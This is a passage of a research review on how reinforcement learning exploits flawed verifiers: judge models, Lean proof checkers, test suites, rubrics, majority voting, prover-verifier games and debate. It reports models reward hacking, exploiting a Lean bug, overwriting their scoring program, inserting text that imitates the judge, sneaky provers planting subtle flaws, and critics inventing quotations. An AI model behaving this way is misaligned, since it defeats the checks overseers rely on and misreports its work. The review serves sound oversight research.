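Many judges also accept responses that contain no solution but have some superficial feature that sways them. In one study, OpenAI's o1 accepted an average of 6.0% of such responses, and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In another study, a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

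A judge's error rate can also rise as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. An error rate that a developer measures before training may therefore be far too low by the end.

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading response on each of 471 problems. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool. In the worst case, one kind of response fooled one judge 77.9% of the time. Two judges that give the verdict directly accepted at most about 1% of the responses of each of six representative kinds. The researchers suggest that these judges are harder to mislead because misleading text has less written reasoning to steer.

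### Proof checkers and formal statements

A wrong result can get past a proof checker in two ways. The software may accept an invalid proof, or a valid proof may establish a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

Faulty statements are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) checked five sets of Lean problems in 13 published versions. The paper's tools raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The same problem can appear in several versions, so these counts are not error rates. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without any error message.

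A statement that is too weak leads to a false accept. Harmonic's Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, solved a problem attributed to Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. If a statement is accidentally false, no correct answer can pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

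The same gap affects research mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

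Faults in the software are rarer. Lean has a small core, the kernel, that is supposed to check every proof, but in versions before 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel let one command report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had passed this way. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

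Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, is less worried about deliberate exploitation. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. But AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and in 2026 there was a short spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. The two views are compatible, because reinforcement learning can reward a proof that passes only because of a bug, whether or not the model was looking for one.

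Lean's community had to rule out both kinds of fault in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
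- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false theorem. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing in the original files could tamper with the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed the kernel and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

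The length of the search and the strangeness of the proof didn't matter here. Nobody had to read 17 million lines, because a false accept would have required either a mistake in a short, public statement or flaws in every checker. A test suite or judge model offers no comparable guarantee, since a learner can produce answers that the verifier's designer never considered.

### Training against test suites and rule checkers

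The mildest result comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in which Chuyifei Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a standard collection. One version of the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps, and scored both on new problems with the larger suite.

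The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished 0.20 points apart on new problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger suite would have rejected and found that about 48% were wrong. In most of the other cases, the larger suite's verdict was doubtful.

False accepts didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang doubled its length. Their rate was at its long-run level from the first few steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. The false accepts therefore rewarded mistakes the models were already making, and training didn't noticeably increase those mistakes. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for at most 800 steps, so these results don't establish that the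 tests would be safe for a stronger learner or a longer run.

A rule checker did much more damage in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the model's rule gave the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passed.

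The researchers built a stricter checker that renames all the trains and cars before it applies the rule, so a list of old names fails while a rule about red cars still works. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the original checker's score kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

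The experiment used one run per checker and one type of puzzle. The stricter checker closes the loophole that the model used, but it isn't exact either. A long rule that describes each eastbound train by its individual features could still pass without capturing any general pattern.

Helff and colleagues also looked for the same shortcut in finished models. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR used it. GPT-5-nano used it on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, including 74% of the hardest quarter, whereas the larger GPT-5 used it on four. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort made the shortcut more common. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, so the comparison between model families is weaker evidence than the training experiment. Two open models show the same pattern. Olmo-3-32B never used the shortcut, but a version with longer RLVR training used it 13 times.

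This result probably differs from Zhang's largely because the shortcut, listing names, works on every puzzle, so a reward on one puzzle makes the model more likely to use it on all the others. An incorrect program that passes three tests for one Python problem usually doesn't help with the next problem. Task difficulty may also matter, because a model that can't find the real rule gives up no reward by listing names.

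### Training against judge models

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based matcher, then added a small judge model that reviewed only the answers the matcher had rejected. With the matcher alone, the best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0. An off-the-shelf judge with 1.5 billion parameters raised it to 57.3 and lengthened training by 25.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned this judge. Among answers that the matcher had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But training against the improved judge went worse. After about 450 iterations, the training reward surged while GPT-4o's independent score fell steeply, because the learner had found meaningless responses that the judge accepted. The best model from this run scored 55.6, barely better than with the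 matcher alone.

The off-the-shelf judge had similar weaknesses when the researchers attacked it directly, but the learner never exploited them. They suspect their learner was too weak. If so, the good result might not hold with a stronger learner. They also trained against a judge that gives its verdict directly. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and performance didn't collapse.

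Training runs under identical conditions can end differently. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on known misleading inputs prevented such collapses, but a new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer to a particular question should meet. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge credits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models served as the standard and had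 no influence on training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| False accepts, as a share of all verdicts before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
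| Wrong share of newly credited criteria during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising shares of wrong credits don't prove exploitation by themselves, because a model that has stopped improving meets few new criteria, so random judging errors make up more of its new credits. But with the weak judge, the training reward also kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the last measurement and was still improving. Learners with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

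The judge typically marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied. The mix of error types stayed almost constant during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need the panel. They measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed when its prompt included the rubric. This change shrank while the model was really improving and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training reward gave no such warning under the weak judge, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

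A better judge can't repair a poor rubric, though. Gupta and Joshi report that after training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model, on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. This resembles the problem of a faulty formal statement, where the check works but tests the wrong thing.

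### Rewards from the learner's own majority vote

Some methods train a model without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The learner and verifier then share errors, because when the most common answer is wrong, the verifier rewards it.

Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a question, and only two of them match. An exact verifier would reject all ten. A majority vote accepts the matching two and rejects the other eight, so 80% of the rewards are right, but the only answer it reinforces is wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The second figure is high mostly because wrong answers rarely agree with one another.

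If the model learned each question separately, majority voting would drive it towards whichever answer was most common at the start. Its final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the initial majority was correct. In one study, that share was about 74% on MATH-500 and 27% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Real training can do better, because what the model learns from one question may correct its majority answer on another.

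The method can work well on small sets of questions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, although Gupta and Joshi warn that this model may have seen the problems before. Larger and longer runs tend to fail. In one full-scale training study, every reward derived only from the model itself led to collapse by roughly step 1,000, even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising.

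Average accuracy can hide the damage. In another study, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems during training and gained only 0.7%, but the average score stayed level or rose. The average can hold up because the models answer more reliably on problems they already usually got right, while rarer correct answers disappear.

A little outside information can help a lot. One method accepted the majority answer only if a Lean proof supported it. The resulting models averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, while models trained on the true answers averaged 35.56. Another method used correct labels for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when the method selected the problems to label, but not when they were picked at random.

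### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. By their account, random errors mostly slow learning, but false accepts that the learner can reproduce lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the learner can't turn into a reward reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

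The audits and training runs mostly fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but led to a worse result. The tests in Zhang's experiment accepted plenty of wrong code but did little damage. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that the error rate still matters, though. Their two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, and only the one that made more of them misled the learner.

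The conclusion is also easier to apply after training than before it. Gupta and Joshi classify the errors in the MBPP tests as ones the learner can't exploit, but the evidence is that three small models didn't exploit them within 800 steps. Zhang's audit, which needed only 16 sample programs per problem, predicted quite well which problems would reward wrong code, but not whether those rewards would harm the model.

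The learner's earlier training also affects which errors it exploits. In one study from the survey, the learner could overwrite the program that scored it. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which included this kind of cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

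The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results rest on a single run or one pair of learner and judge. The survey found audits of verifiers for long tasks in which an agent uses tools, but no studies that trained a model against those verifiers. It also found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once.

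Moya and colleagues have begun to develop the theory of exploitable errors that the survey found missing. They derive conditions under which training raises the verifier's reward while correctness falls. They also propose a correction that uses true correctness labels for a sample of responses. The correction reduced reward hacking and increased the share of correct responses in contextual bandits, a simplified setting where one decision does not affect the next.

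## Experiments that train provers, debaters and verifiers against each other

If a learner finds answers that fool its verifier, a developer can retrain the verifier on those answers and start again. The learner may then find a new weakness. Experiments can show whether the verifier gets harder to fool with each round or whether the advantage only shifts back and forth between the two.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

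Kirchner and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover. In the sneaky role, it was prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier was usually a much smaller model, and it was trained on different problems from the prover.

Each round trains a fresh copy of the initial verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then restarts from its initial weights and trains against the new verifier.

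To calculate the reward, the training program takes a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracts the batch's average from each verifier score. A solution below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its score if it fits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. For example:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
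|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover earns no more for a correct solution with a low score than for a wrong one. The theorem behind the game assumes that a correct solution always earns the helpful prover more, but dropping this assumption worked better in practice.

Within each round, both provers became more convincing, and the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The sneaky prover needed more training steps to reach that point in later rounds. However, the two provers shared weights, so the delay could have come from interference between the roles rather than from a better verifier.

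Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train separate attackers, whose only role was to fool the verifiers from five rounds. The attackers generally needed more training steps against later verifiers. After the first round, no attacker managed within 8,000 steps to break a verifier that had one hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

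Surviving 8,000 steps doesn't establish soundness, because a longer or different attack might succeed. The researchers also chose the mix of old and new solutions by checking whether the one-thousandth-size verifier became more robust over the rounds, so its improvement is partly a result of selection. They kept the same mix for the other sizes, so the improvement there is better evidence.

### The size of the verifier

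Training went similarly when the verifier had between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover trained with it was accurate, but its solutions were also hard to follow.

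Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover of the same size as its verifier may easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They also say that poor settings could explain both failures, since they tuned the training for only one size.

### Two other rewards

One alternative reward follows the theorem more closely. A solution that fits the prover's role receives the verifier's score, and any other solution receives a fixed penalty. With this reward, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and did not start rising until round 5.

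The likely reason is that the two provers quickly developed different styles. The verifier could then separate correct from wrong solutions by style without checking the mathematics, so a wrong solution in the helpful prover's style could fool it. To measure this, the researchers trained a very small classifier to identify which prover had written a solution. Under the original reward, the classifier was nearly perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Under the alternative reward, it could still separate the two provers easily in later rounds.

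The other alternative removes the roles and rewards the prover only for a high verifier score. This resembles ordinary training against a learned reward model, with a new reward model in each round. The prover trained until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, and solutions from the whole run were then added to the next verifier's training data.

Accuracy generally took longer to drop in later rounds, although the one-thousandth-size verifier had a setback. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute improved most. But when the researchers attacked these verifiers with provers trained specifically to write convincing wrong solutions, robustness had increased only in some cases. Retraining a verifier on the errors that a learner happens to find doesn't reliably protect it from a learner that searches for errors in another way.

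### Human readers and lost accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check. When they trained a prover only to reach the right answer, its solutions became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the initial model, and far more of them were correct.

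This result comes from 75 contractors, who made nearly 16,000 judgements with a limit of 45 seconds each. The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, which suggests that the flaws had become subtler. Practice should have made them more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline. The same pilot found no significant change in how accurately people judged solutions from the runs that rewarded only convincing the verifier.

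The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid this loss by having a separate translator rewrite the solver's answers. Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers were correct, as were 56.9% of the translated solutions. Their own version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%.

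The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The prover in the ordinary game had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low accuracy, while the translator could work from the solver's full reasoning. The translator also kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be almost the same as the solver's and isn't evidence that the translations are easier to check. The evidence for easier checking is that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first. Kim and Lee show only two rounds and didn't test with human readers.

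### Verifiers that ask questions

In these games the verifier reads one message and gives a score. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also tests verifiers that can exchange several messages with a prover.

The first task is to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points, have the same pattern of connections. The verifier's network is too limited to decide every case alone. When it could question a single prover, it learned to answer almost perfectly. It gained nothing from a prover that sent only one message, or from formats with two provers, including debate. A simple way to solve the task is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. A verifier that can't ask questions can't use this method, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute most of the difference between formats to the task having this simple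 solution, so the result doesn't show which format is better in general.

The second task is to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. Half the programs are correct, and the other half contain a subtle bug that makes at least one test fail. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In each of eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned both models from scratch on all earlier conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every format did better than a verifier trained alone, and the two question-and-answer formats gained the most, around 11%.

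Some of that gain may come from a fault in how the verifier was trained on its own. This verifier and the debate verifier both started out rejecting too many programs, and training on conversations selected for right verdicts made this worse. For example, if half the programs are correct and a verifier accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the buggy ones, three quarters of its right verdicts are rejections, so it trains on far more rejections than acceptances. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true label made the verifier trained on its own much more accurate. This had little effect on the average accuracy of the other formats, but in all of them it reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts.

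### Debate without training

In early experiments on debate with language models, researchers selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most convincing one.

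They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is probably because better arguments help the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, which has worse passages to quote.

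The advantage is less certain when the judge can see the same information as the debaters. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and others tried several kinds of task in which the debaters differed from the judge only in being more capable. Hammond and Adam-Day summarize the results as showing that debate beat consultancy but was little better than a judge working alone. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

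### Debaters trained against a fixed judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates about the same kind of story. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts and then kept fixed. The model argued against copies of itself, and training favoured speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. They trained in two rounds, each starting from the same initial debater and using all the data collected so far.

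The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the initial model. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it watched two trained debaters than two untrained ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Training consultants to be more convincing brought no such improvement.

The debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The researchers also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Its assessments of the debaters' strength had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge.

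Most of the benefit came from seeing a case for each answer, and didn't seem to depend on debaters exposing each other's errors. Verdicts were equally accurate when debaters gave a single round of simultaneous speeches and couldn't reply to each other. When the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. The researchers also had one debater always defend the right answer, which isn't guaranteed when a model chooses its own answer.

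### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both generator and critic, without using the problems' known answers. The generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves about two thirds of the problems by itself and votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

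| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward from the known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training against the judge and training on the known answers. The gain at peak accuracy is small, but the difference afterwards matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for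 much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Part of the delay may simply come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so it would take longer to discover how to fool the judge. Slower learning doesn't easily explain the difference in behaviour, since late in debate training the generator still hadn't developed the tricks that appeared without a critic.

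The researchers also looked for cycling by pairing generators and critics from slightly different points in training. The generator improved against fixed critics until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against fixed generators until about 25%. Win rates were fairly stable after that, with no clear sign of cycling. However, each player only met opponents from up to 5% of the run earlier or later, so this test could miss a slow return to much older strategies.

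A weaker judge gained more from extra rounds of argument. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, one critique improved its accuracy, and a reply from the generator improved it further. With the reply, it was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with one critique. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' threshold, because a judge may be weak enough to need help but still able to follow an argument.

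### When the critic fools the judge

The stability depended on keeping the critic's messages short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

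Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also raised trivial objections to the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question.

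In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to persuade the judge with false criticisms, yet the generator's accuracy still rose. Both are possible under the theory of random verifier errors. For example, the generator can keep improving with a judge that accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, even though that judge's verdict is a poor guide to whether any particular solution is right.

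To test whether a better critic could help, Kenton and colleagues trained one with the known answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the fixed judge of the truth. The slow learning was therefore partly due to the judge, which may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. They also cite work that approximated training by selecting the best of several samples. In that work, adding critiques helped, but optimizing the critic added little.

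Prover-estimator debate, whose theory allows for arguments too complex for the critic to refute, has also had a first test with trained language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning on long reading and reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory, but still report that the incentives were misaligned.

### Proof verifiers that label their own training data

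In debate, the judge usually stays fixed, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) retrains its verifier as the learner improves. The learner writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and the verifier lists any problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it listed. The researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the listed flaws were real. When they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

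The learner must also assess its own proof. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%. A learner that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why can still earn 24% of the full reward, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. But the self-assessment is graded against the verifier's score, so if the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof full marks, the learner can earn the full reward by calling it perfect.

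As the learner improved, its errors became harder to find, and the researchers used some of its new proofs to retrain the verifier. At first people labelled these proofs with help from the verifier. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The second checker votes on whether the reported problems are real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis found a real problem, it gets a score of 1.
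4. The procedure discards unclear cases.

Running the verifier repeatedly helps only with errors that it sometimes catches. If it always misses a certain type of error, the procedure labels proofs whose only errors are of that type as correct and trains the next verifier to accept them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

Evidence from another project suggests that such checks are necessary. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a proof verifier once instead of in rounds. They kept a label only if five judgements from three models all agreed, and then had people check samples from 30 groups of proofs. Only 18 groups passed. In the other 12, the models' unanimous labels disagreed with human judgement too often. In the groups that passed, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time.

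Experts judged that the final DeepSeek learner had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results, the system generated many proofs and refined them until one passed all 64 checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. The expert grades are independent evidence that the loop produced correct proofs. Some of the other reported gains were measured with the system's own verifier, so they can't reveal errors that the verifier always misses.

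Shao and colleagues' verifier was reliable enough to train their learner, although the learner started each iteration as a copy of the verifier and so was the same size. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover doesn't become more robust. Both results can hold because only Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover to fool the verifier. Shao and colleagues' learner had no instruction to write wrong proofs and could earn some reward by admitting its errors. Their verifier might not withstand a learner trained to deceive it.

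### Labels, rounds and new opponents

A verifier that does well against its training partner may have learned only that partner's habits. A stronger test is to freeze the verifier after training and train a new opponent against it.

| Experiment | Source of correct labels | Rounds | Test with a new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers | Five in the attack tests | Newly trained attackers with three rewards |
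| Kim and Lee | Known answers | Two shown | None reported |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, programs | Test cases | Eight | None reported |
| Arnesen and colleagues | None for the debaters; human verdicts trained the judge | Two | A second judge, but no new debater |
| Kenton and colleagues | None during debate training | One continuous run | Only opponents from nearby points in the same run |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts, then the verifier and second checker in the last two iterations | Total not stated | None reported |

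The strongest evidence that retraining a verifier makes it harder to fool comes from school mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues study a setting closer to the case where nobody has the answers, but they never retrain their judge, and its reliability depends partly on a word limit. Shao and colleagues come closest to a verifier that improves without new human labels. To test whether the automatic rounds removed their final verifier's blind spots or reinforced them, researchers could train a new prover to get wrong proofs past it and have experts check the proofs the verifier accepts.

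## Experiments that train models against an attacker

In adversarial training, the attack serves as the verifier. It can be weak (it searches too little), stale (it was built against an earlier version of the model) or narrow (it tries only certain kinds of input). In each case, training can end with a model that resists this attack but fails against others.

### Image classifiers and one-step attacks

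Attacks on image classifiers can usually change each colour value in an image by only a small amount, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates once whether raising or lowering each value would increase the classifier's loss, then changes every value by the full amount allowed in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each. PGD finds more errors, but training against it takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

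Suppose a classifier fails when certain colour values change by 4 but not when they change by 8. FGSM tests only the change of 8 and misses the error, while PGD with steps of 2 reaches 4 and finds it.

Training against FGSM can suddenly produce a classifier with many such gaps, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Wong and colleagues identified the problem in 2020 and showed that starting FGSM from a random point could prevent it.

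In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated the classic experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then reran the training, saving the weights much more often. In one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. FGSM and PGD had mostly changed each image in similar directions, but by the end their directions were unrelated. A three-step PGD attack also failed to reveal the collapse, as accuracy under it rose to 86%.

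Recent papers explain the collapse in different ways. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links it to gradients that concentrate on a small part of the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network overfits to a trigger. Pan found that along the path from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the fragile region because moving there barely changes the loss. But Pan also found that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too, so training may actively push the weights toward collapse.

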